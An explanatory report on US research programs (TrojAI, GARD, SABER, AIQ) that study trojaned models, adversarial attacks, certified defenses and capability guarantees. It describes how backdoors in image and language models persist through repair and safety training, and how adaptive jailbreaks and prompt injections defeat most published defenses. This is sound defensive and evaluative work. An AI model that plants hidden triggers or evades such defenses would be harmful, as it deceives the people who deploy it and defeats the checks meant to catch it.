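*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports that trojans disturb this symmetry. A trojan makes the model classify triggered pictures from other classes as the target class, so the classes no longer play equal roles. To repair a model, the researchers overwrite its last layer with a randomly oriented set of evenly spaced rows and freeze it. They then fine-tune all the earlier layers on a little clean data, so their features rearrange around the new rows. In one experiment on models with photo-filter triggers, the clean set was 5% of the data. The researchers leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

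### Repairing language models, and certified repair

SRI designed Tele-LoRA for language models. It records a model's internal activity on harmless sentences, from which a small network predicts a correction to the weights. This takes much less memory than fine-tuning, but the small network must first be trained on examples of known trojaned models. *CROW* (2024) needs neither these examples nor a clean reference model. It assumes that a language model's internal state changes smoothly from layer to layer on clean text and abruptly when a trigger is present, so it fine-tunes the model to keep the changes smooth.

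None of these methods comes with a guarantee. *Certified mitigation* would prove that no trojan within stated limits can control the model, however the attacker adapts. Reese and colleagues say the field needs more such methods. They mention randomized smoothing, but it adds noise during training, before the buyer in TrojAI's scenario has the model.

### How TrojAI scored a repair

A repair can fail by leaving the trojan in place or by ruining the model. TrojAI combined both in a score called *Fidelity*:

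Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before.

Suppose a trojaned classifier has an ASR of 95% and an accuracy of 98%.

| Repair | ASR after | Accuracy after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the trojan but ruins the model | 0% | 20% | 1.00 × 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Preserves the model but leaves the trojan | 90% | 97% | 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.05 |
| Does fairly well at both | 10% | 93% | 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.85 |

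TrojAI also includes clean models in the test, because a buyer may not know whether a model has a trojan. Clean models have no ASR to reduce, so TrojAI sets the first factor to 1 and scores them only on how much accuracy they keep. Zhu and colleagues also call their measure Fidelity, but theirs is the final accuracy minus the final ASR, divided by the original accuracy, so their scores are not comparable with TrojAI's.

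### The 2024 rounds

The image round in June 2024 had 288 test models, according to NIST. Reese and colleagues compare SRI's two methods with simple *weight pruning*, which removes some of a model's weights.

| Method | ASR after | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| SRI, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
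| SRI, correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The paper's text gives the last score as 0.94. Either figure is excellent, but SRI's network was trained on 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, and few buyers would have such a collection. The network also needs suitable reference images. In a separate test on earlier TrojAI models, using images from a different domain raised the remaining attack success rate from 18% to 29%. The trojan also stays in the weights, because the network corrects the model's activity as the model runs.

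The language-model round in October 2024 was much harder. NIST provided one clean and one trojaned model for training, and 21 models for the test. Each repair was allowed an hour of computing time per model, without access to the test prompts. The score used MMLU instead of accuracy. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%.

The leaderboard's average Fidelity must include the clean models, so the best entry's score of 0.520 does not mean that it removed about half of the trojans' effect. That entry left an average ASR of 66%, so its Fidelity on the trojaned models alone could not have been above about 0.34 unless the repair had raised their MMLU scores. The MMLU averages fit a test set of 12 trojaned and 9 clean models, in which case leaving all 21 untouched would score 9/21, or 0.429.

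| Entry | ASR after | Average MMLU | Average Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 66.3% | 0.578 | 0.520 |
| SRI | 58.6% | 0.523 | 0.507 |
| NIST's example | 76.1% | 0.591 | 0.455 |
| SRI, another entry | 77.3% | 0.589 | 0.447 |
| *No repair (calculated)* | – | – | *0.429* |
| Perspecta and Indiana University | 75.5% | 0.554 | 0.418 |
| SRI and Stony Brook University | 40.5% | 0.251 | 0.298 |
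| PL-GIFT | 58.3% | 0.234 | 0.224 |

The best entry beat NIST's baseline example by only 0.065. If the example barely changed the clean models' MMLU scores, Fidelity on the trojaned models was about 0.18 for the best entry and about 0.05 for the example. Three of the seven entries did worse than no repair. The two lowest-scoring entries reduced the models' MMLU scores to chance level, yet the trojans still worked 40% and 58% of the time.

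### Why removal remains unsolved

In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, program manager Kristopher Reese called distillation into a smaller model "a pretty reliable mitigation" for some triggers. The final report, however, describes removing a trojan completely without damaging the model as an unsolved scientific problem, because defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.

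NIST could measure what remained of a trojan because it had planted the trigger. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate before or after a repair. Even a buyer who has found one trigger can't rule out a second. Safety training doesn't guarantee a trojan's removal either, since some trojans in language models have survived it.

Kaneko's 2026 result offers defenders some help with trojans planted through poisoned data. Suppose an attacker uses 1,000 examples, labeled as triggered or not, to teach a model when to misbehave. A defender with 1,000 similar labeled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognizes the same triggers, since the attacker's model had to learn the rule the same way.

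Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples. Neither did better than chance when the rule was a hard lattice problem.

The argument doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or choose the randomness in training, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction. It also deals only with recognizing triggers, so the defender would still have to remove the trojan. The defender would have to get the labeled examples by deliberately trying to provoke the model or by investigating an attack that had already happened.

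## Attacking the defenses: GARD and SABER

A model that never had a trojan, or has had one removed, still has the adversarial weaknesses of any ordinary classifier. DARPA announced GARD in February 2019 to develop general defenses against attacks that exploit them. SABER, announced in March 2025, is meant to assess how much these weaknesses matter on a battlefield.

### Defenses that kept failing

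By 2019 researchers had proposed dozens of attacks and defenses. Most defenses targeted specific attacks their designers already knew about, and new attacks soon got past them. The program's solicitation, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described researchers as increasingly pessimistic about whether good defenses were possible, and mentioned theoretical work suggesting that deep networks would always be vulnerable.

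The most promising defense was adversarial training, which TrojAI later used to make some of its image classifiers harder to fool. It works against any method of attack as long as the alteration stays within a chosen limit, such as 8 brightness levels out of 255 for each pixel. But it makes training slow, and it doesn't protect against changes beyond that limit, such as a sticker, which alters only a few pixels but can change them completely.

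GARD aimed to develop a theory of what makes models vulnerable and how far a given system can be defended, and to create defenses that work against whole classes of attack. DARPA excluded projects that dealt only with specific attacks. Teams working on defenses had to cover still images and either audio or video. The program was to last four years, starting with single sensors and ending with combinations such as video and sound.

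Bruce Draper, who later managed GARD, described in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* how attackers had learned to fool a commercial AI malware detector and then used this against the company's customers. He worried more about self-driving cars, because disabled brakes could hurt someone and a bad film recommendation would not.

### How GARD scored a defense

DARPA planned to compare four accuracies:

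- *N*, with no attack and no defense
- *P*, under attack with no defense
- *B*, under attack with an existing defense
- *M*, under attack with the new defense

The first score was the share of lost accuracy that the new defense recovered,

(*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*),

and the second compared this recovery with that of the existing defense,

(*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*).

Suppose an attack cuts a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 10%. An existing defense raises it to 30% and a new one to 70%. The new defense scores 60/80, or 0.75, on the first measure and 60/20, or 3, on the second. Those scores would have met GARD's second-phase targets for images, 0.7 and 2. The final phase required 0.95 on the first measure, so accuracy under attack would have had to reach 86%.

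For audio and video, the final target on the second measure was 100. In the example, no defense can recover more than 80 points, so a new defense could score 100 only if the existing one recovered less than one point. DARPA evidently thought existing defenses for audio and video were close to useless. DARPA's program page and its 2021 announcement of GARD's tools contain no scores against any of these targets, so they don't show whether the program met them.

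Both measures also depend on the strength of the attack. If the testers' attack is weak, *M* will be high and the defense will look good.

### Why the attacker must know the defense

One simple defense is to compress each picture before the model processes it. Compression discards fine detail, which is what many adversarial patterns consist of, so an attacker who doesn't know about the compression will often fail. An *adaptive attack* takes the defense into account, in this case by looking for a pattern that survives compression. A defense that looks strong in other tests can therefore look weak against an adaptive attack.

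The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* concluded that tests without adaptive attacks are of very little use because they don't support reliable conclusions about a defense. For example, Chiang and colleagues broke a defense against adversarial patches that had been considered the best practical one available. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from about 71% without an attack to 14%.

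Like TrojAI, GARD kept testing separate from research. Organizations contracted to develop defenses could not also build the testbed, and a government evaluator designed the test scenarios and ran the evaluations. At least one scenario in each phase had to take place in the physical world.

But DARPA also restricted the program to published attacks and ruled out inventing new ones to develop the defenses. The testers could adapt a published attack to each scenario, for example by making a digital attack work on a printed object, but this is a weaker test than designing an attack around a particular defense. GARD's testers did go further in some cases. *Scenarios*, part of the documentation for the program's testbed, Armory, lists adaptive attacks among the threats to image classifiers and speaker-identification systems.

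### What GARD released

DARPA (2021) made the program's tools public that December. Draper compared this to cryptography, where people publish their methods so others can try to break them. There were four main releases.

*Armory*, the testbed, runs a defense against a set of attacks under fixed conditions so that others can repeat the test. Its scenarios include tracking pedestrians through simulated streets and classifying land from radar and optical satellite images when the attacker can alter only one of the two. In a speech-recognition scenario, the attacker tries to make the transcript contradict what the speaker said while leaving most of the words unchanged.

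The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a software library of attacks and defenses. It predates GARD, and IBM is one of its main developers. GARD paid for more datasets and better evaluation methods. Armory uses ART to run many of its attacks. Draper said that ART was for people who build AI systems, while Armory was for the groups that test them.

The *APRICOT* dataset contains photographs of printed patches in real places. The researchers designed each patch to make an object detector report one of ten kinds of object that wasn't there. *APRICOT* (2019) calls it the first public dataset of its kind, as far as its creators knew. *Segment and Complete* (2021), which presents a defense that finds and removes patches, says the dataset has 1,011 photographs of 60 patches.

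The patches in APRICOT's photographs can't be changed to target a new defense, so APRICOT can't provide an adaptive test. A later version, DAPRICOT, contains photographs of blank green boards instead. It also records the lighting, so a tester can design a patch against a particular defense and insert it into the picture as if someone had printed it. Each scene appears at three distances, three heights and three camera angles.

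The training material came from Google and includes "test dummies", which are defenses known to be broken that people can use to practice finding flaws. DARPA explained that developers often believe a defense works against many attacks when a slight variation can defeat it.

### The transfer to the Pentagon

In March 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, announced that the agency had given some of its tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the US military. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

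Two Six Technologies' planning document *Armory open-source strategy* describes how the company, which had built Armory for GARD, began reworking it in 2023 for JATIC, a CDAO project on tools for testing AI. The company started with a copy of the GARD version and changed it radically. It planned to replace the old public version with the new one, named Armory-library, by the end of that year.

CDAO therefore had GARD's testbed developed further, and anyone can still use the result. But this doesn't show that a test with Armory has ever led the military to change or reject a system.

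### A defense with a proof

A defense that withstands a good adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. A *certified defense* comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. This guarantee is narrower than those in AIQ, which concern AI capabilities in general.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a certified defense against patch attacks. It acknowledges support under HR001119S0026, the number of GARD's solicitation. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) lists the same number and also names GARD in its acknowledgments.

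Their classifier votes on what a picture shows using one vertical band at a time, with the rest of the picture blanked out. The class with the most votes wins. A patch can change only the votes of the bands it touches, so it cannot change the result if the winning class is far enough ahead.

Suppose the picture is 32 pixels wide, each band is *s* pixels wide, and the patch is *m* pixels wide. One band starts at each column, and bands that run off the right edge continue on the left, so there are 32 bands. A band touches the patch if it starts anywhere from *s* − 1 columns before the patch to the patch's last column. The number of such bands is

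*m* + *s* − 1.

A patch 5 pixels wide touches 8 bands when each band is 4 pixels wide. If the patch covers columns 11 to 15, for example, it touches the bands that start at columns 8 to 15.

In the worst case, all eight bands switch their votes from the winner to the runner-up. The winner loses 8 votes and the runner-up gains 8, so the lead shrinks by 16. In general, the winner is safe if its lead is greater than

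2(*m* + *s* − 1).

A lead of exactly this size is also enough if the winner would win a tie.

| Votes before the attack | Lead | Worst case after the attack | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 dog, 6 cat | 20 | 18 dog, 14 cat | Yes |
| 24 dog, 8 cat | 16 | 16 dog, 16 cat | Only if dog wins ties |
| 22 dog, 10 cat | 12 | 14 dog, 18 cat | No |

The argument holds for any kind of neural network, whatever the patch looks like, wherever it is and however the attacker designed it. The third row has no certificate, but an attacker would still have to find a patch that switches at least six of the eight votes, and such a patch may not exist.

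Earlier methods of this kind relied on random sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) protected classifiers against small changes to the whole picture by adding random noise many times and counting how often the classifier chose each class. Another method showed the classifier a few randomly chosen pixels. For small pictures of handwritten digits, there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels out of 784, too many to check, so the certificate holds only with high probability. With 32 bands, a computer can check every one. Levine and Feizi found that this exact count raised the share of certified pictures by about 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes.

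Widening the bands makes the classifier more accurate, but it also lets the patch touch more of them. With bands one pixel wide, the patch touches only 5, but each band contains so little of the picture that the classifier gets just 73% of pictures right. With bands 11 pixels wide, it gets 92% right, but the patch touches 15 bands, so a certificate requires a lead of 30 votes out of 32. Bands 4 pixels wide certified the most pictures.

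### What the proof is worth

*Clean accuracy* is the share of pictures that a model gets right when nobody attacks it. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which its answer is both correct and provably safe. The table compares the band method with the practical defense that Chiang and colleagues broke.

| Defense | Pictures | Patch, in pixels | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under a tailored attack |
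|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bands | CIFAR-10 | 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 57.6% | Above the certified figure |
| Bands | ImageNet | 42 × 42 | 44.6% | 13.9% | – |
| Earlier practical defense | ImageNet | 42 × 42 | About 71% | None | 14% |

Levine and Feizi designed the attack on their own defense. The bands' votes are all-or-nothing, which gives an attacker no gradual changes to follow, so Levine and Feizi attacked a version with graded scores and then tested the results on the real defense. Its accuracy on 500 pictures stayed above the certified level, as the proof requires, and well above that of an undefended model.

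The method was a large advance on CIFAR-10, where the best earlier certified defense had a certified accuracy of 30.3% and a clean accuracy of only 47.8%. On ImageNet, the two defenses in the table both end up at about 14%, but a better attack could push the practical defense lower, while no patch of that size can push the certified one below 13.9% on the same pictures. In exchange for this guarantee, the certified defense is much less accurate when nobody is attacking.

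The guarantee also covers only one square patch of a known size. Two separate 5-pixel patches could touch 16 bands, which even a unanimous vote would barely withstand. Small changes spread over the whole picture touch every band, so the proof doesn't apply to them. When Levine and Feizi tried such an attack, their classifier did somewhat worse than an undefended one.

Later researchers combined the method with vision transformers, a newer type of image model. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that this work certified more pictures with less computation, without a substantial loss of ordinary accuracy.

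### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training still helps protect image models, but it does not make them safe. *ARMOR++* (2026) tested attacks on classifiers that detect faked images. Against one detector with adversarial training, a standard attack succeeded 6.1% of the time and the paper's new attack succeeded 19.8% of the time. Testing with only the standard attack would have underestimated the risk by about a factor of three. The researchers did not tailor their attack to the defense, and they say a fully adaptive test is still needed.

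Language models are in a worse position. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 recent defenses against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. For most of the defenses, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. DARPA had described much the same pattern for image classifiers in 2019.

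A proof like Levine and Feizi's would be hard to produce for a language model. Their proof assumes a limit on the attacker, such as a patch 5 pixels wide. A chatbot user can send almost any text, so there is no obvious limit to assume.

GARD's practice of having someone other than the developer attack the system has caught on. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer commissioned the security company Gray Swan to test its language model before release. Gray Swan used an automated attacker trained on techniques people had used in the real world. The tests covered harmful requests, help with hacking and prompt injections. Because the developer chose and commissioned the testers, they were less independent than GARD's government evaluator.

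Draper told the Open Source Initiative that no defense would stay perfect forever, just as in ordinary computer security. He hoped that if developers all used the same toolbox, they could get a new defense quickly after each new attack.

### Why the field is different

GARD excluded attacks on military systems, while SABER studies only those attacks. SABER covers AI that interprets sensor data, such as the vision system of a self-driving vehicle. It excludes generative AI, so other programs, such as AI Forge, cover language models.

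In a laboratory, the attacker usually has a copy of the model and complete control over its input. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) lists difficulties an attacker faces outside the laboratory. The attacker may know little about the model. An adversarial patch that works on a screen also has to work when printed, despite weather and glare, and from the changing angles and distances of a moving camera. The vehicle carrying the camera may have other sensors that contradict it.

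Distance also affects certified defenses. A sticker that appears 5 pixels wide from 40 meters away appears about 10 pixels wide from 20 meters. With bands 4 pixels wide, the lead needed for a certificate rises from 16 votes to 26 as the vehicle approaches.

DARPA therefore treats laboratory results as an upper limit on how well those attacks would work in practice. But they don't limit the risk to a whole system, because the model is only one of its parts. Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's program manager, argued in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that research had focused too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the system's surroundings, sensors, communication links or training data. Several weak attacks might do more damage together than any one of them does in a laboratory.

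Simulation would be a cheaper way to look for such failures. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) recommends automated searches for dangerous situations before a system enters service. So far, researchers have validated the technique only on ordinary faults and unusual situations. The paper lists jamming and deceptive signals as next steps.

### SABER's teams and exercises

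A *red team* plays the enemy in a test. SABER is meant to build one for military AI and produce methods that other parts of the Pentagon can reuse. Companies and universities develop the attack techniques, and one contractor combines them into a toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. Separate "blue" teams supply the systems to be attacked, which they have already developed for other purposes.

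The plan covers 24 months:

| Months | Activity | System | What the red team tries to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Preparation | – | – |
| 5–13 | First exercise | Self-driving ground vehicle | Average speed on the way to a goal |
| 14–22 | Second exercise | Autonomous drones | Share of missions completed |
| 23–24 | Final reports | – | – |

Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The first uses only existing tools and provides a baseline. The red team has a few months between experiments to improve its methods. It must attack the AI part of the system, so breaking into the steering directly doesn't count. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the experiments also vary how much the red team knows, from full access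 to the model to almost none.

Speed and completed missions are better measures than the number of wrong labels, because a vehicle can misread an object and still reach its goal. But SABER's main score combines this damage with the effort the attack requires:

effectiveness = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and the *θ*'s are weights that add up to 1. The targets for the three later experiments are increases of 10%, 20% and 40% over the baseline.

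Suppose the weights are 0.6 for performance and 0.2 each for time and cost. In the first experiment, the red team slows a vehicle from 10 meters per second to 8, so *P* is 0.8, and *T* and *C* are both 0.5. The score is 1/0.68, or 1.47. Later the team slows the vehicle by the same amount, but *T* and *C* have fallen to 0.1 each, so the score rises to 1/0.52, or 1.92. That 31% increase exceeds the 20% target, even though the attack does no more damage than before.

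Counting effort makes sense because an attack is more dangerous if it takes less time and fewer resources. But the score measures how efficient the attackers are, and a commander who wants to know how far to trust the vehicle would need *P* by itself. Bastian (2025) calls the reciprocal of the score a stand-in for security risk in his slides for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. The reciprocal goes down as attacks improve, so a lower number would have to mean a higher risk.

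Bastian also states in the slides that military red teams have no adequate tools. One picture on that slide is credited to the website of ART, the toolbox GARD had helped develop. ART was designed for people who already have the model they want to test, whereas SABER's attackers may have to gain access first and then deliver the attack outdoors.

SABER doesn't fund defenses. The red team will share what it learns with the systems' owners, but fixing the systems is outside the program.

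### What remains secret

DARPA planned to start SABER in November 2025, but two of its contracts are dated 1 February 2026. BAE Systems received one worth $3.9 million (SAM Daily, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026), and Lockheed Martin received one worth $4.7 million (BidPulsar, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the schedule began with the February contracts, the ground-vehicle exercise started around June 2026 and will end around February 2027.

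The public may not learn SABER's results. The program is classified at the Secret level, and everyone at the exercises needs a security clearance. Researchers must get DARPA's approval before they publish any work, including work done at universities. DARPA shares its guide to which details are classified only with eligible organizations that request it.

There are good reasons for this, since a list of attacks that work on a military vehicle would help an enemy. But it means that outsiders can't try to reproduce or break the results, which is the test GARD relied on. If DARPA publishes nothing, outsiders won't know whether the laboratory attacks mostly failed in the field or worked too well to disclose.

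Another DARPA program is even more secret. DARPA's *Bordeaux* (2026), a solicitation from March, describes its subject in one sentence as research on "cyber security performance in AI". The 36-month program is classified Top Secret with special access restrictions, and bidders had to qualify for a classified addendum to learn what DARPA wanted them to do.

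## Proving what a model can do: AIQ

AIQ is much more open than SABER. In its solicitation, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), DARPA expected the work to be unclassified and urged teams to release their software as open source. The program's goal is to find mathematics that can guarantee what a generative AI system can do, and when and why it will fail.

DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) contrasts AI with bridges, jets and rockets, which engineers can build reliably because mathematics describes how those things behave. Generative AI has no similar mathematics, so buyers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

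### What a score of 95 supports

If a model correctly answers 95 of 100 test questions, and those questions are a random sample of the ones it will face in use, then its accuracy in use is between 88.7% and 98.4%, with 95% confidence. This is already a mathematical guarantee, and it holds for any model, however large or poorly understood.

Now suppose all the test questions were about one region, but 30% of the questions in use are about another, where the model is right only 60% of the time. Its accuracy in use is

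0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%,

which is below the whole interval. A bigger test of the same kind makes the problem worse. With 9,500 right answers out of 10,000, the interval narrows to about 94.6% to 95.4%, and the accuracy in use is still 84.5%.

If nobody knows how the model does on the unfamiliar questions, the guarantee has to assume that it gets them all wrong. With a share *s* of unfamiliar questions and a lower limit *L* from the test, the guaranteed accuracy is only

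(1 − *s*)*L*.

For *s* = 30% and *L* = 88.7%, that is about 62%. An enemy who can choose the inputs might raise *s* to 100%, and then the test guarantees nothing.

DARPA also blames careless scoring for some apparent surprises, such as abilities that seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If its accuracy on each step improves from 80% to 95%, and errors are independent, its score jumps from 11% to 60%. The all-or-nothing scoring makes a gradual improvement in the underlying skill look sudden.

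### The same question in other words

DARPA's favorite example of the problem is a reworded question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which credits AIQ, measured how much rewording matters. The researchers tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. A language model wrote several new versions of each question. The researchers discarded versions that shared too many words with the original, then used two automatic checks to remove any whose meaning had changed. They set the tested models to choose the most likely next token every time, so that chance would not change the answers.

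Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than about 5 percentage points, but the answers to individual questions were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% when the researchers took its most common result across all the wordings of each question. The two results differed on 16.5% of the questions, but gains on some canceled losses on others.

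Some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no answer, because the researchers counted declining to answer a factual question as a separate result. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-3.5's results differed on 21.8% of questions. It was right on 9.1% with the original wording and 6.8% by majority, so changes to or from a right answer can account for at most 15.9% of questions. The rest of the changes must be cases where the model gave a wrong answer to one wording and declined to answer another. That is still inconsistent, but it matters less to someone who needs a correct answer.

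On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every model's average accuracy across the wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than its accuracy on the original. The models may have seen the published wording during training. Some of the new versions may also have changed the problem, since people who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed with the automatic checks 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to late-2026 models.

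The experiment shows that DARPA's complaint was justified, but it doesn't provide a guarantee. Soheil Feizi, who co-wrote the paper and the GARD-funded certified defense against patches, is on a team that hopes to provide one. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*, he and colleagues there and at New York University aim to build "a certifiable safety net" for language models, partly with a technique called smoothing. Unlike the bands of a picture, the ways to word a question can't all be listed, so a similar proof for text would have to state which rewordings it covers.

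### Three levels of capability

DARPA divided the problem into three levels. The solicitation gives a different test for each.

| Level | What a theory should predict | Planned test |
|---|---|---|
| Specific problems | How a model will do on problems close to those it has already attempted | Predict results on problems left out of the data, to within 5% of the actual value |
| Classes of problems | How it will do across a whole region of related problems | Predict its responses correctly, with brevity also counting |
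| Natural classes of problems | Which model design suits a given class | Pick the model that will do best, such as Llama or Phi-2 for logical reasoning |

At the first level, one suggested tool is *Lipschitz continuity*, a limit on how fast a function's output can change. Suppose a model's preferred answer leads the runner-up by 2 points, and each unit of distance the input moves can change that lead by at most 8 points. Then moving the input by less than 0.25 can't change the answer. This also partly solves the rewording problem, because it covers rewordings that stay within that distance.

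The second level includes *composition*, where one task needs several skills. If a model succeeds at each of two skills 90% of the time, and combining them makes neither harder, it will succeed at both 80% to 90% of the time. With ten such skills, the range is 0% to 90%, so separate tests reveal very little about performance on the combined task. A useful theory would have to explain how failures at different skills are related.

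At the third level, the user instead starts with a class of problems and asks which architecture would handle it, ideally before anyone pays to train a model. This is the most speculative level, and DARPA left work on architectures for the second half of the program.

Teams in AIQ's first technical area derive theorems and write software to demonstrate them, while teams in the second test the theorems on large models. No organization may work in both areas, and a separate government team helps design the tests. The plan was to test every method on open models such as Llama and at least one other model, which might generate images instead of text. The evaluators would also fine-tune these models, presumably so that theorists could not look up the models' published scores.

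The 5% target is demanding, but a forecast can meet it without being supported by any proof. And if the omitted problems come from the same benchmark as the rest, a method can succeed without predicting anything about how a model will perform in the field.

### A theorem about questioning a model

The clearest theorem among the papers that credit AIQ is about what an auditor can learn by asking a model questions. The solicitation had cited one of its authors, Carey Priebe of Johns Hopkins University, as a source for the Lipschitz approach. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, consider an auditor who can't see a model's parameters and wants to know, for example, whether its developer fine-tuned it on sensitive data. The auditor has *n* other models for which the answer is known, and proceeds in four steps:

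1. Ask every model the same *m* questions.
2. Turn the replies into lists of numbers and measure how much each pair of models differs on each question.
3. Use these differences to place the models on a map, with similar models close together.
4. Train a classifier to tell from a model's position which group it belongs to.

Some questions help more than others. For a question *q* and two models *f* and *f*′, Helm and colleagues write the squared difference between the replies as

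*α*₁(*q*)*φ*₁(*f*, *f*′) + … + *α*ᵣ(*q*)*φ*ᵣ(*f*, *f*′).

Each of the *r* terms stands for one way in which models can differ. The factor *φ* measures how much these two models differ in that way, and *α* measures how well the question brings it out. If *α* is zero, the question reveals nothing about that difference. Let *ρ*₁ be the chance that a randomly chosen question has *α*₁ = 0, and so on for the others. The theorem then states that the chance that no classifier using the map can beat guessing is at most

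*ρ*₁ᵐ + … + *ρ*ᵣᵐ + *γ*(*n*),

where *γ*(*n*) shrinks toward zero as the number of known models grows.

The first terms come from the chance that random questions miss a difference. If 80% of questions don't reveal a given difference, the chance that *m* random questions all miss it is 0.8ᵐ. With three such differences, 22 questions bring the sum of these chances down to about 2%. If 99% of questions don't reveal a given difference, the auditor needs 489 questions for the same result.

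The theorem assumes that the auditor draws questions independently, that every difference has some chance of showing up, and that turning replies into numbers doesn't erase the distinction between the two groups. These assumptions are mild, but the conclusion is also weak, since even a classifier that is wrong 49% of the time beats guessing. A second theorem guarantees nearly the lowest possible error, provided that different replies never become the same list of numbers. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that real methods meet this last condition only approximately.

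The term *γ*(*n*) is harder to determine because it depends on how the two groups of models are distributed. For any fixed number of known models, in some cases the classifier does little better than chance. An auditor therefore can't calculate the whole bound without further assumptions.

Helm and colleagues tested the idea on 100 fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. For half of them, the training data included questions and answers about politics and government. Political questions separated the two groups much better than unrelated questions, which still did better than chance on average. Two other tests involved detecting hidden instructions to persuade users and finding systems with access to restricted documents. In all three tests, values of *r* and *ρ* estimated from the data predicted how quickly errors fell as the auditor asked more questions.

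This is useful evidence that the theory describes something real, and an auditor could use it to choose better questions. But the auditor still needs labeled models similar to the suspect one, a requirement that was also a major obstacle for TrojAI's weight-based detectors. The theorem also doesn't establish how accurate a model will be in use.

Two other papers credit a shared AIQ award and deal with the cost of testing. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) uses stored replies from previously evaluated models to cut the cost of running a benchmark on a new model by up to a factor of ten. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (November 2026) addresses cases where few stored replies are available. Cheaper benchmarks would let buyers test more models, or test them more often, but predicting a benchmark score does not establish how that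 score relates to use.

AIQ has also funded theory that is further from any product. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025), which credits an AIQ grant alongside several others, studies how a very simple kind of network learns to add up its inputs over time. Simple networks are often the only ones researchers can analyze exactly, and the results may eventually help explain larger ones.

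### MAGNET

Kitware, which also has a SABER contract, leads testing in AIQ. Its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a $3.7 million contract to build the Mathematical Assurance and Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit, or MAGNET. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, which tests a model, MAGNET tests a theory about models by checking whether the theory's guarantee matches what happens when its assumptions hold.

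Each theory gets an *evaluation card*, which records the claim, the conditions under which it should hold and the details needed to test it. The claim might be that a method can predict a certain Llama model's accuracy on algebra problems to within 5%, given its answers to 200 problems drawn at random from the same pool. MAGNET would run the model on the remaining problems and compare the result with the prediction. Kitware calls the card a "contract" between developers and evaluators. Writing down the claim in advance makes it harder for a theorist to excuse a failure by adding a condition afterward.

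Many guarantees are probabilistic, so a single failure doesn't refute them. If a bound should hold 95% of the time, about 10 failures are expected in 200 independent trials, while 30 would be strong evidence against it. Even 200 successes wouldn't prove the theorem, though they would show that its assumptions were close enough to the truth in those trials.

Kitware also plans to generate difficult questions from outside a theory's original domain. If a guarantee fails there, the theorem may still be correct, because the questions may violate its assumptions. The failure would show a buyer where the guarantee stops applying.

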